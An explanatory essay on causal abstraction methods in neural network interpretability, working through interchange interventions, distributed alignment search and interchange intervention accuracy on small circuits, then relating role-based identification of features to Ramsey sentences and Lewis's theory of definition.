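# What causal abstraction methods establish about the internal features of neural networks

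## Features, causal models and interventions

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher writes the algorithm as a few variables with rules for computing them, changes some internal state of the network, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm. If it does so over many trials, she has evidence that the network contains a state that responds to certain inputs and affects the output in a certain way. She may still not know whether other states in the same network fit this description equally well, whether the state is anything more than what it does, or what, if anything, it represents. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have run into these problems in the last few years, and philosophers have argued about closely related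 ones for about a century.

### Networks and their features

A neural network takes in numbers, which might encode the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, and turns them into other numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units, called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, and the activations then vary with the input.

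*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network in which two first-layer neurons together encode whether two inputs are equal. The first neuron gives the inputs weights of 1 and −1, the second gives them weights of −1 and 1, and both replace negative totals with zero. When the inputs are 1 and 1, both neurons output 0. When they are 1 and 0, the neurons output 1 and 0, and when they are 0 and 1, the neurons output 0 and 1. The two outputs are therefore equal exactly when the inputs are equal, and the later layers depend on this. Neither neuron encodes equality alone, because either can output 0 whether or not the inputs are equal.

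Anyone can follow the arithmetic in a network of this size. In larger networks, too, a researcher can read and change every weight and activation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model are, in an obvious sense, already known. But a list of several billion multiplications does not help anyone understand why a model refused a request.

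A feature is a variable inside a network that researchers take to track something and to affect the output. A neuron, a direction or a larger part of the network's activations can carry it. The activations of a layer with a thousand neurons form a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a weighted mixture of neurons. Researchers moved from single neurons to directions largely because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that is both "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any subspace, and treats whether a given subspace means anything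 as a separate empirical question.

Interpretability papers sometimes use "feature" for an internal component and sometimes for the property of the input that the component tracks, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends the standard philosophical distinction between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that represents something, and its content, which is what that state represents. A feature in the sense defined above is a vehicle, or at least a candidate for one.

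### Why decoding is not enough

The survey's definition has two parts, and the predictive part is much easier to establish. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. They run the network on many inputs labelled with that property, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe on them. In the simplest case the probe is linear, meaning it takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant. If it does well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the property is decodable from that layer.

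This can happen even when the network doesn't use the property. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later computation depending on it. The probe may also have picked up something merely correlated with the label, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. And a sufficiently flexible probe can compute the property itself from activations that don't encode it in any interesting way. Hewitt and Liang partly address this last problem by training the same kind of probe on random labels and measuring how much better it does on the real ones. That comparison doesn't show whether the information is merely left over.

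In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, for example, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count squares and rectangles. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and keeps a separate vector of activations, called a token, for each. Theirs reached 100 per cent accuracy. In the final layers, a linear probe could recover the total count from the token of a single object more than 90 per cent of the time. But when they copied such a token from the run on one image into the run on another with a different count, the answer did not change. In the middle layers, by contrast, probes recovered the count poorly from the object tokens, but copying one of these tokens from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

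The experiment used one small network and 20 pairs of images, and with three or four objects the copied token often moved the answer only part of the way towards the other image's count. So it is not obvious what information the middle-layer tokens carry, but it seems clear that either measure can be high when the other is low.

In language models, the separation between what a probe can decode and what affects the output is less stark. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that detects whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and broke those activations down into 16,384 learned directions. They ranked the directions by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. The tops of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Removing the shared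 directions changed the answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of directions that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on about 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for random directions. The overlap was far above chance, and even the probe-only directions had some effect, so a probe is a reasonable guide to where to look for directions that affect the answer.

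To find out whether a network uses what a probe detects, someone has to change the activations and watch the output. Amnesic probing does this by deletion. If *h* is the vector of activations and *w* the probe's direction, the researcher replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* · *w*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*,

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *w* and leaves the rest alone. If the network then does worse at its task, the deleted information probably mattered (assuming that the deletion did not damage something else as well). If it does no worse, the result is harder to read, because the network may hold the same information in a second place.

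### Causal models and interventions

Experiments of this kind require a precise definition of changing one thing while leaving the rest alone, which causal models provide. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, together with a function for each variable that computes its value from other variables. One variable is a parent of another if changing it, with everything else held fixed, can change the other's value. Variables without parents are inputs, variables that are parents of nothing are outputs, and the rest are intermediate. If the dependences contain no cycles, the model can run in only one way, starting from the inputs and working forwards.

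An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. The variable then keeps the chosen value whatever values its parents take, while downstream variables keep their original functions. This differs from observing that the variable has the value. For example, seeing a barometer's needle low is evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle low with a finger is not.

A neural network is a causal model in this sense, with activations as the variables and weights that determine the functions. Researchers call it the low-level model and compare it with a high-level model, a simpler algorithm that they suspect the network carries out.

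The strength of a conclusion depends on the kind of evidence behind it. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal in language models. If activations at some layer correlate with refusing, a researcher can conclude only that refusal is decodable there. If overwriting those activations makes the model refuse, she has much stronger evidence and can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions she tested. She still cannot conclude that she has found the unique mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

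### A circuit with four inputs

The problem is easiest to see in a model small enough to work through by hand. Geiger, Harding and Icard base theirs on a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983 and that has since been used to test abstract thought in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within one pair (same or different) matches the relation within the other. The correct answer is yes if one pair is two diamonds and the other is two smiling faces, or if one is a diamond and a square and the other is a smiling face and a frowning face. The answer is no if one pair is two diamonds and the other is a smiling face and a frowning face.

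An obvious algorithm is to judge each pair and then compare the verdicts. Let A1, A2, A3 and A4 be inputs that take the value 0 or 1, and let same(x, y) be 1 if x and y are equal and 0 if they are not. (Engineers call this function XNOR.) Then

B1 = same(A1, A2)

B2 = same(A3, A4)

C = same(B1, B2).

For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first two values agree, so B1 is 1. The last two differ, so B2 is 0. B1 and B2 differ, so C is 0. Setting B2 to 1 by hand without changing the inputs leaves B1 at 1, so B1 and B2 now match and C becomes 1.

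| Run | A1, A2, A3, A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 set to 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B2 set to 1, A3 flipped | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B2 set to 1, A2 flipped | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the lower rows, where the intervention holds B2 at 1, flipping A3 does not change the output, because A3 affects C only through B2. Flipping A2 has the same effect as it does without the intervention.

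Together these facts give the causal role of B2, meaning the causes and effects of its value, both in a normal run and under intervention. In a normal run, B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 agree and 0 if they do not. B1 and B2 together determine C, whether B2's value was computed from A3 and A4 or set by an intervention. The Stanford AI Lab uses the same notion in an introduction to causal abstraction, with the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds two of them, and the test is whether some hidden state "plays the same causal role" as that partial sum.

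But there is another way to build the circuit. Instead of pairing neighbours, pair the inputs crosswise:

E1 = same(A1, A3)

E2 = same(A2, A4)

C = same(E1, E2).

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1 this gives E1 = 0 and E2 = 1, where the neighbour pairing gave B1 = 1 and B2 = 0. The output is 0 in both cases. This is no accident of the example. For values of 0 and 1, same(x, y) equals 1 + x + y, if one counts modulo 2 (so that even totals become 0 and odd totals 1). Substituting B1 and B2 into the formula for C gives

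C = 1 + (1 + A1 + A2) + (1 + A3 + A4) = 1 + A1 + A2 + A3 + A4 (mod 2).

So C is 1 exactly when the number of ones among the inputs is even. The order of the inputs doesn't affect C, so neither does the way the circuit pairs them. Pairing the inputs crosswise, pairing the outer two and the inner two, and counting the ones without any pairing all give the same answer on each of the sixteen possible inputs.

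Someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which of these algorithms is running, however many trials she observes. Williams and colleagues mention this as a common motivation for looking inside networks, because many algorithms can perform any given task.

The coincidence between these two pairings depends on having only two values. Given a diamond, a square, a diamond and a circle, neighbour pairing finds two differences and outputs yes, while crosswise pairing finds one match and one difference and outputs no. Inputs with more than two values would therefore expose the crosswise circuit, but not a lookup table that stores the correct answer for every combination.

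Interventions can distinguish the two circuits. Holding B2 fixed in the neighbour circuit leaves the output dependent on A1 and A2 but not on A3 and A4. Holding E2 fixed in the crosswise circuit leaves the output dependent on A1 and A3 but not on A2 and A4. An engineer who can hold the right state fixed and flip A2 will therefore know within two runs which circuit she has. A diagram labels the right state, but in a trained network researchers don't know in advance which activations to hold fixed. They have to search for them with an alignment map, a function that redescribes the activations before anyone matches them with the algorithm's variables. They then typically test a match with interchange interventions, which copy in values from runs on other inputs, much as Huang and Chang did.

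### Role, nature and content

Suppose the engineer finds a state in a network that behaves as B2 should under every test. We can still ask what occupies B2's role. In the hand-built network, the third and fourth neurons of the first layer do. Philosophers call such an occupant the realiser of the role. For a trained network, the claim that there is only one realiser needs a separate argument. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing may be one of several structures that would do so. Joshi and colleagues would treat this as a question of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence determines a single answer or leaves several that it cannot distinguish. They add that identifiability concerns what can be recovered and does not settle which entities exist.

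A separate question is whether the realiser has a nature beyond its role. In one sense it obviously does. The two neurons have particular weights, and their activations are stored in a memory chip as patterns of electric charge, none of which follows from the description of B2. But people also know weights and charges by what they do, and one may wonder whether describing things this way ever ends at something with a nature of its own. A theory can use a Ramsey sentence to state roles without naming what fills them, and philosophers disagree about how much such a sentence leaves out.

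Geiger, Harding and Icard let A1 and A2 stand for shapes and A3 and A4 for facial expressions. On that reading, B2 represents that the two faces have the same expression. They set three conditions for this: B2 must carry information about whether the expressions match, the system must use that information to do the task, and it must be possible for B2 to misrepresent whether they match. The circuit meets the last condition because, if someone sets B2 to 0 when both faces are smiling, B2 has the value for differing expressions, and the output is wrong as a result, provided that B1 is correct. All of this assumes that the content of the inputs is already settled, as they acknowledge. If A3 and A4 instead stand for the directions of two arrows, B2 represents sameness of direction, even though the circuit's functions and the results of every intervention on it are unchanged.

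## How a network is tested against an algorithm

To search a trained network for B2, the value the four-input circuit computes from its second pair of inputs, a researcher first has to define when some of the network's activations correspond to B2. The theory of causal abstraction provides definitions of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. Researchers have also applied these definitions to weather patterns, batteries and epidemics.

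### When two models agree

Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. They have different variables, so comparing them takes two dictionaries. The dictionary τ converts a complete set of values for the network's variables into a complete set of values for the algorithm's. The dictionary ω converts interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if

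τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Here L_i is the network with the intervention in place, and Run gives the values that all the variables have once the computation has finished. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run, and converts the result into the algorithm's terms. On the right, she converts the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. She has to end up with the same values either way. Feeding the network an input counts as an intervention on its input variables, so the condition also requires the two models to agree on ordinary runs.

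Geiger, Harding and Icard take their definition from 2017 work by Rubenstein and colleagues. They let both mappings from the network to the algorithm, one for values and one for interventions, be partial. Most settings of a few thousand activations have no counterpart in a three-line algorithm, and the condition doesn't apply to them. But every value and every intervention in the algorithm must have at least one counterpart in the network.

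Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also require that interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and that a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first. Fixing a variable at 1 meets both requirements. Replacing a variable's value with its opposite fails the second, because doing it twice restores the original value.

### Grouping neurons

A constructive abstraction adds a requirement about where high-level variables such as B2 are located in the network. Each high-level variable must have its own group of low-level variables, and no two groups may overlap. For each group, a function computes the high-level variable's value from the activations in that group alone. Some low-level variables may belong to no group. The condition above must then hold for interventions that set all the variables in one or more groups.

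The hand-built network from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how this works. It has four inputs, X1 to X4, two layers of four neurons, and an output Y. The neurons in the first layer compute

H1 = max(0, X1 − X2)

H2 = max(0, X2 − X1)

H3 = max(0, X3 − X4)

H4 = max(0, X4 − X3).

(Engineers call the function that replaces negative numbers with zero ReLU.) Let p = H1 + H2 and q = H3 + H4. When the inputs are 0 or 1, p is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they differ, and q does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output adds up the first two of these numbers and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

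Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

We assign H1 and H2 to B1, and H3 and H4 to B2. Each B is 1 if its two neurons have equal values and 0 if they do not. We assign Y to C, which is 1 when Y is 0 and 0 when Y is positive. The second layer belongs to no group.

| First pair | Second pair | p, q | Second layer | Y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Different | Same | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
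| Same | Different | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row depends on the last two output weights being negative. The formula above uses −0.99, but a reader may find 0.99 in the original. With positive weights, the input 1, 0, 1, 0 would give Y = 1.98 and therefore the answer no, but the correct answer is yes because both pairs differ. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues subtract the corresponding terms in a larger version of the network, and Geiger sets the weights to −0.999999 in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, the notebook that accompanies their paper.

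An interchange intervention needs a base input, which the network processes, and a source input, which supplies the values to copy. In this example, the base is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the source is 1, 0, 1, 1. On the base input, all four first-layer neurons are at 0, so Y is 0 and the answer is yes. On the source input, H1 is 1 because the first pair differ, and the other three neurons are at 0. The intervention runs the network on the base input again, but sets H1 and H2 to 1 and 0, their values from the source run, before the second layer runs. Then p is 1 and q is 0, Y is 0.01, and the answer changes to no. In the algorithm, the same intervention sets B1 to 0, its value on the source input, and leaves B2 at 1, its value on the base input. B1 and B2 now differ, so C is 0, which matches the network's answer.

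The source input produces a no by itself, so we need a second test to rule out that the copy simply carried that answer across. We change the base to 1, 1, 1, 0, so that the base and source inputs both produce a no. But with H1 and H2 copied from the source run, p and q are both 1, Y is 0 and the network outputs yes. The algorithm predicts this too, since B1 and B2 are now both 0.

Any interchange among binary inputs leaves p and q at 0 or 1, and the table covers all four combinations, so testing every pair of inputs is unnecessary. The circuit is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network on binary inputs.

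Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every such grouping amounts to dropping some variables, merging others, and then merging values. Here the grouping drops the second layer, treats H1 and H2 as a single variable whose value is a pair of numbers, and merges the values (1, 0) and (0, 1). B1 then indicates whether the first two inputs differ, but not which was larger.

Other groupings fail. For example, assigning B1 to H1 alone fails with base 1, 1, 1, 1 and source 0, 1, 1, 1. Copying B1 in the algorithm changes the answer to no, but H1 is 0 on both inputs, so copying it in the network changes nothing. The crosswise circuit, which compares A1 with A3, also fails if its variable E1 is assigned to H1 and H2. These neurons are at 1 and 0 on both 1, 0, 1, 1, where E1 is 1, and 1, 0, 0, 1, where E1 is 0, so no function can compute E1 from them. The test therefore rejects the crosswise circuit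 for this grouping, even though the circuit gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs.

The match can fail for activations that no input produces. H1 and H2 can't both be positive on any input, since X1 − X2 and X2 − X1 can't both be positive. Setting both to 1 while the second pair match makes H1 and H2 equal, so the rule for reading B1 predicts a yes. But p is then 2, Y is 0.02, and the network answers no. The definition still holds because the functions that read off the high-level values can be partial. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define them only for activations that the group takes on some input, so interchange interventions suit the theory better than arbitrary settings.

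Changing the input range can also break the match. If the first pair differ by 200 and the second by 1, then Y = 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, and the network outputs "no" although both pairs differ. With a weight of −0.999999, this happens only when one difference is about two million times the other. In Geiger's notebook, where each object is a pair of decimals between −1 and 1, the network's output matched the prediction on all 2,048 interchange interventions he tried.

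### Changing the coordinates

Trained networks rarely divide up this neatly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that has two inputs and says yes only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

H1 = 0.94 X1 − 0.34 X2

H2 = 0.34 X1 + 0.94 X2,

where the weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, rounded. It answers yes if H1 + H2 is more than 1.8. The obvious algorithm stores the first input in a variable V1 and the second in V2, and checks that both are 1.

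With 0, 1 as the base input and 1, 1 as the source input, copying V1 gives the algorithm V1 = 1 and V2 = 1, so it predicts yes. In the network, H1 is 0.60 on the source input and H2 is 0.94 on the base input, so copying H1 gives a total of 1.54, and the network outputs no. The algorithm therefore fails the test if V1 has to correspond to H1.

The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating it back gives X1 and X2 as the new coordinates. Copying X1 from the source run and rotating the result forward again sets the neurons to 0.60 and 1.28. Their total is 1.88, so the answer is yes, as predicted. The network had two separate variables, each spread over both neurons, and the earlier test failed because the researcher looked at one neuron at a time.

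A rotation is one kind of translation, which is an invertible redescription of a model in new variables. The translated model computes each new variable by converting the new values back into the old ones, applying the old functions, and converting the results forward. The conversion loses no information, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues regard the two models as equivalent descriptions of one causal set-up. They prove that every translation is an exact transformation. But the dictionary ω can be complicated, because fixing one new variable may require changing several old ones or the functions that compute them.

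Geiger, Harding and Icard make this vivid with a second circuit, M*, which takes the same four inputs as the original circuit and computes

D1 = same(A1, A2)

D2 = same(same(A1, A2), same(A3, A4))

C = D2.

D2 works out the whole answer in one step and C copies it. D1 affects nothing. No component compares A3 with A4 and passes on the verdict. But D2 says whether the two verdicts match and D1 gives the first verdict, so between them they determine the second. Define

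B1 = D1

B2 = same(D1, D2).

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B2 is 0, which is correct because A3 and A4 differ. The definition can also be reversed, since D2 = same(B1, B2). It is therefore a translation, and it turns M* into exactly the original circuit.

Setting B2 to 1 in M* requires D2 to agree with D1, so the right operation is to replace D2's function with same(A1, A2). Fixing D2 at 1 would not work, because C would then be 1 whatever A2 was. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, replacing the function changes C from 0 to 1. Flipping A3 then makes no difference, and flipping A2 changes C back to 0. The original circuit behaved the same way when B2 was held at 1.

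One can also do this as an interchange intervention. Suppose the base input is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source input is 1, 0, 1, 1. On the source input, D1 and D2 are both 0, so B2 is 1. Copying D2 itself into the base run would leave C at 0. Instead, one can convert D1 and D2 to B1 and B2 in both runs, copy B2 from the source run into the base run, and convert back. D1 then stays at 1, D2 becomes same(1, 1) = 1, and C is 1.

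Does M* really contain B2? Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge a strong intuition that M* doesn't implement the original algorithm, but they are inclined to say that it does, and they attribute the intuition to our standards for a good explanation. Under their definition, the answer depends on which class of translations we choose. An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network, relative to a class of translations, if some translation in the class turns the network into a model of which the algorithm is a constructive abstraction. They propose that this is what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, given a suitable class.

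If the class contains only linear maps, it excludes the translation of M* above, because no weighted sum of D1 and D2, with or without a constant added, is 1 when they match and 0 when they differ. If the class instead contains every invertible function, then under mild assumptions a network that solves a task provably implements every algorithm for that task.

Most interpretability researchers use linear maps. One argument for this is that later layers can easily read out whatever is linearly encoded. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map. Csordás and colleagues found an exception in smaller networks. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction gave the symbol and whose order of magnitude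 gave its position. When a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so a rotation can't put them in separate coordinates.

### Searching for the rotation

In the examples so far, someone already knew where to look for the variables. With a trained network, a researcher could try every grouping of neurons, but there are about 43 million ways to assign each of just 16 neurons to B1, B2 or neither, and none of them captures variables that are spread over the same neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation from examples. For a single variable, it works as follows.

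1. Choose a layer of the network and decide how many coordinates, k, the variable gets.
2. Start with an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the layer's activations (and may also reflect them) without changing any lengths.
3. Draw a base input and a source input, run the network on both, and record the layer's activations, h_b and h_s.
4. Compute R h_b and R h_s. Replace the first k coordinates of R h_b with those of R h_s, and multiply the result by the inverse of R to return to neurons.
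5. Let the network continue from these activations to its output.
6. Perform the same interchange on the algorithm. Its output is the target.
7. Adjust R to bring the network's output closer to the target, and go back to step 3.

The adjustment in step 7 uses gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, but leaves the network's weights unchanged. A related method, interchange intervention training, uses the same targets to change the weights so that the network comes to match the algorithm.

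To look for two variables at once, the researcher gives each its own block of coordinates and can copy the blocks from two different sources. Some coordinates usually belong to neither variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the general hypothesis that an invertible function splits the activations into one block for each variable of the algorithm and an extra block for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. In DAS, this function is a rotation.

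Stanford NLP's *A Little Guide to Causal Abstraction* implements steps 3 and 4 with one line of code to rotate each set of activations, one to copy the coordinates and one to rotate back. If training finds a rotation that produces the expected outputs, the guide's conclusion is "we claim there is an alignment".

The targets specify only the network's output. The researcher doesn't specify what values the k coordinates should take, or check directly that they take one value when A3 and A4 match and another when they differ. If DAS finds B2, it is because copying those coordinates has the effects that copying B2 would have. The advantage is that the researcher doesn't need to guess how the network encodes the variable, but all the evidence for the alignment then comes from the effects of the copies.

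A rotation of a layer of n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 adjustable quantities, which is 120 for 16 neurons and more than eight million for 4,096. With that many, training could find a rotation that works only on the inputs it was trained on, so the researcher should test it on new ones.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. When each base input is also its own source, the copying changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

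An exact transformation either holds or fails, and in trained networks it usually fails somewhere. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, which measures how nearly it holds. The researcher must choose how to score the similarity of two outcomes, how often each intervention comes up, and how to summarise the scores. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) scores similarity as 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores. Beckers and colleagues instead take the largest discrepancy over all interventions. The choice affects how far one can rely on the result, because an IIA of 95 per cent may mean that errors are scattered at random, or that the match fails every time on one kind of input that makes up a twentieth of the sample.

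The score also needs a baseline. If a researcher tests B1 with base and source inputs drawn at random from the sixteen binary inputs, B1 will have the same value on both half the time. In those cases the algorithm predicts that copying B1 will change nothing, so an alignment that picks out coordinates with no effect will score 50 per cent. An alignment that copies the whole layer will also score 50 per cent, because it produces the source's answer, which is correct whenever B2 has the same value on both inputs.

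According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. This is right if the researcher has tried every intervention, or has an argument like the one from the table that covers them all. When the inputs are sentences or real numbers, she can test only a sample of interventions. IIA also compares only outputs, whereas an exact transformation requires every high-level variable to agree. In practice, researchers stipulate that a group's activations on an input stand for the intermediate value the algorithm computes on that input. If the stipulation is wrong, the only sign may be a wrong output after some interchange.

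Two related tests also replace activations. Activation patching applies the same copying directly to neurons or larger components, often before the researcher has an algorithm in mind. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever a hypothesis implies that the swap should not matter, then measures how much of its performance the network keeps.

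### Two early applications

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on the four-input circuit's task, with many possible objects in place of 0 and 1. They trained an ordinary feedforward network, in which each layer feeds only the next, until it solved the task perfectly. They did not build the two comparisons into the network. Using DAS, they found a rotation under which the network matched the algorithm on 100 per cent of interchange interventions.

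The rotation seems to have been necessary. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that the search found no direct constructive abstraction, in which groups of neurons in the trained network correspond to B1 and B2. The network had the variables but no neurons reserved for them. Nothing in the training rewards keeping the two comparisons in separate neurons, so we shouldn't expect it to produce a network as tidy as the hand-built one.

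The same team also tested a pretrained language model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence entails another. The sentences in each pair differed in only one word. The algorithm had a single intermediate variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", and DAS again reached 100 per cent. But the team then found that the part of the activations that seemed to encode the entailment could be split in two, with each part encoding one of the words. The network was storing both words at that point and compared them later.

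The score can be perfect even if the network has not yet computed whether the two words stand in the entailment relation. If a researcher copies both words from the source run, the later layers compute the relation from them, and the output is the same as if she had copied the result. Interchange interventions on the relation therefore can't distinguish, at that stage of the computation, a stored result from the two words needed to compute it. Distinguishing them requires a second test, for variables that carry the two words separately.

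In the network trained on pairs of objects, that second test gave the opposite result. The researchers could not split its representation of "the first two are the same" into separate representations of the two objects, and they concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". This result is much better evidence for B1 than the perfect score alone, but obtaining it depended on thinking of the rival hypothesis and testing for it.

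Later in 2023, Wu and colleagues moved from small networks to Alpaca, a language model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. In *Interpretability at Scale*, they gave the model a price and two bounds and asked whether the price lay between them. A natural algorithm for this task has two true-or-false variables, whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. It answers yes if both are true.

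Bau Lab's course page *Distributed Alignment Search* works through an interchange for an algorithm of this kind. With bounds of 5 and 8 and a value of 9.3, the first variable is true because 9.3 is above 5, the second is false because 9.3 is also above 8, and the answer is no. Copying the first variable into a run that answered yes should leave the answer unchanged, since that variable was already true there. Copying the second should change the answer to no. If the copied coordinates carried the whole answer in each case, both copies would produce a no.

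The original DAS was awkward for a model of this size because the researcher had to choose k by hand and retrain for each choice. In Boundless DAS, Wu and colleagues gave each rotated coordinate a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to mix in. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rotation, and so determines how many coordinates the variable needs. The computation required for the original search grows with the number of dimensions times the number of variables, while for Boundless DAS it grows only with the number of variables.

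The researchers concluded that Alpaca solves the price task using two true-or-false variables of this kind. The result was notable at the time mainly for its scale, because it showed that researchers could search a general-purpose language model for the variables of a hypothesised algorithm without first guessing which neurons carried them. The conclusion covers one simple task, and the method could only find variables that the researchers had included in a candidate algorithm.

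### What a high score asserts

Suppose DAS reports an IIA of 98 per cent for B2 in some layer of a trained network. This means DAS found a rotation of that layer's activations and a block of the rotated coordinates that behaves like B2 in most of the interventions tested. In 98 per cent of them, copying the block from one run into another changed the network's output as copying B2 would change the algorithm's. A different block or rotation might score as well, and a linear map can sometimes score highly by exploiting activity that the network does not normally use.

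## Ramsey sentences, causal roles and Newman's objection

A researcher who reports that DAS has found B2 is claiming that something in the network behaves as B2 should. In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that a whole scientific theory could take this form. Instead of naming electrons, physicists could say that something repels its own kind, flows through copper wires and leaves tracks in a cloud chamber. David Lewis later built a general method of definition on this suggestion. His method helps here because it separates the claim that something fills a role from the claim that only one thing does.

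### Defining a term by its role

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis imagines a detective who explains a crime as the work of three people, whom he calls X, Y and Z. His audience can follow the story without knowing who they are. The audience then learns that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard. In Lewis's terms, these three realise the detective's theory.

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, sets out the method for theories in general.

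1. Sort the vocabulary into new terms, which the theory introduces, and old terms, which people already understood. Old terms can be of any kind and need not describe observations.
2. Write the theory as a single sentence T[t1, …, tn], in which the names t1 to tn are the new terms.
3. Replace each new term with a variable, which gives T[x1, …, xn]. Any things that satisfy this formula, in that order, are a realisation of the theory.
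4. Put "there are x1, …, xn such that" in front. The result is the Ramsey sentence.
5. Define t1 as the first member of the one and only realisation, t2 as the second member, and so on.

The Ramsey sentence and the original theory imply exactly the same sentences in the old vocabulary. Someone who wants a theory only to organise what she can already say in that vocabulary therefore loses nothing by using the Ramsey sentence instead.

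If a theory has exactly one realisation, its new terms name the members of that realisation, and if it has none, they name nothing. For example, chemists introduced "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning bodies gave off. No substance does what they thought phlogiston did, so there is no phlogiston.

The case of several realisations is harder. Rudolf Carnap had proposed that the new terms name the members of some realisation or other. Lewis objected that nothing would settle which one, and held that the terms again name nothing and the theory is false. He thought scientists could reasonably hope to avoid this outcome. A stronger theory is less likely to have several realisations, but more likely to have none.

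### A Ramsey sentence for the circuit

In the four-input circuit, the old terms include the inputs A1 to A4, the output C, the function same, and the engineer's talk of runs, variables and interventions. The new terms are B1 and B2. With variables in their place, the theory becomes a formula N(x1, x2), which requires x1 and x2 to be separate internal variables of the network. It also requires that in every run

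x1 = same(A1, A2), unless someone sets x1

x2 = same(A3, A4), unless someone sets x2

C = same(x1, x2), unless someone sets C.

The Ramsey sentence, ∃x1 ∃x2 N(x1, x2), is true exactly when some pair of internal variables meets these conditions. Under Lewis's definition, B2 is the second member of the only pair that meets them.

A circuit wired according to the neighbour diagram contains exactly one such pair. Swapping its members doesn't produce a second one, because x1 has to respond to A1 and A2. A lookup table that goes straight from the inputs to the output contains no such pair, so "B2" doesn't refer to anything in it.

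If any group of neurons can serve as a variable, the hand-built network has several groups that fill B1's role. H1 and H2 together fill it, and the third neuron in the second layer always equals their sum, p. If the engineer adds this neuron to the group and copies all three activations from another run, the extra neuron receives the value it would have had anyway, so the larger group passes every interchange too. By Lewis's rule, B1 then names nothing in the network, even though the network was built to contain it.

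She can exclude this rival by requiring the smallest group that works. Still, the example suggests that Lewis's rule is stricter than interpretability researchers' usage. Lewis regarded his account as a hypothesis about usage, and proposed to test it by finding out whether people would call a theory false if they learned that several things realise it. The Stanford guide's claim that there is an alignment would still be true if there were ten alignments, so its usage is closer to Carnap's rule.

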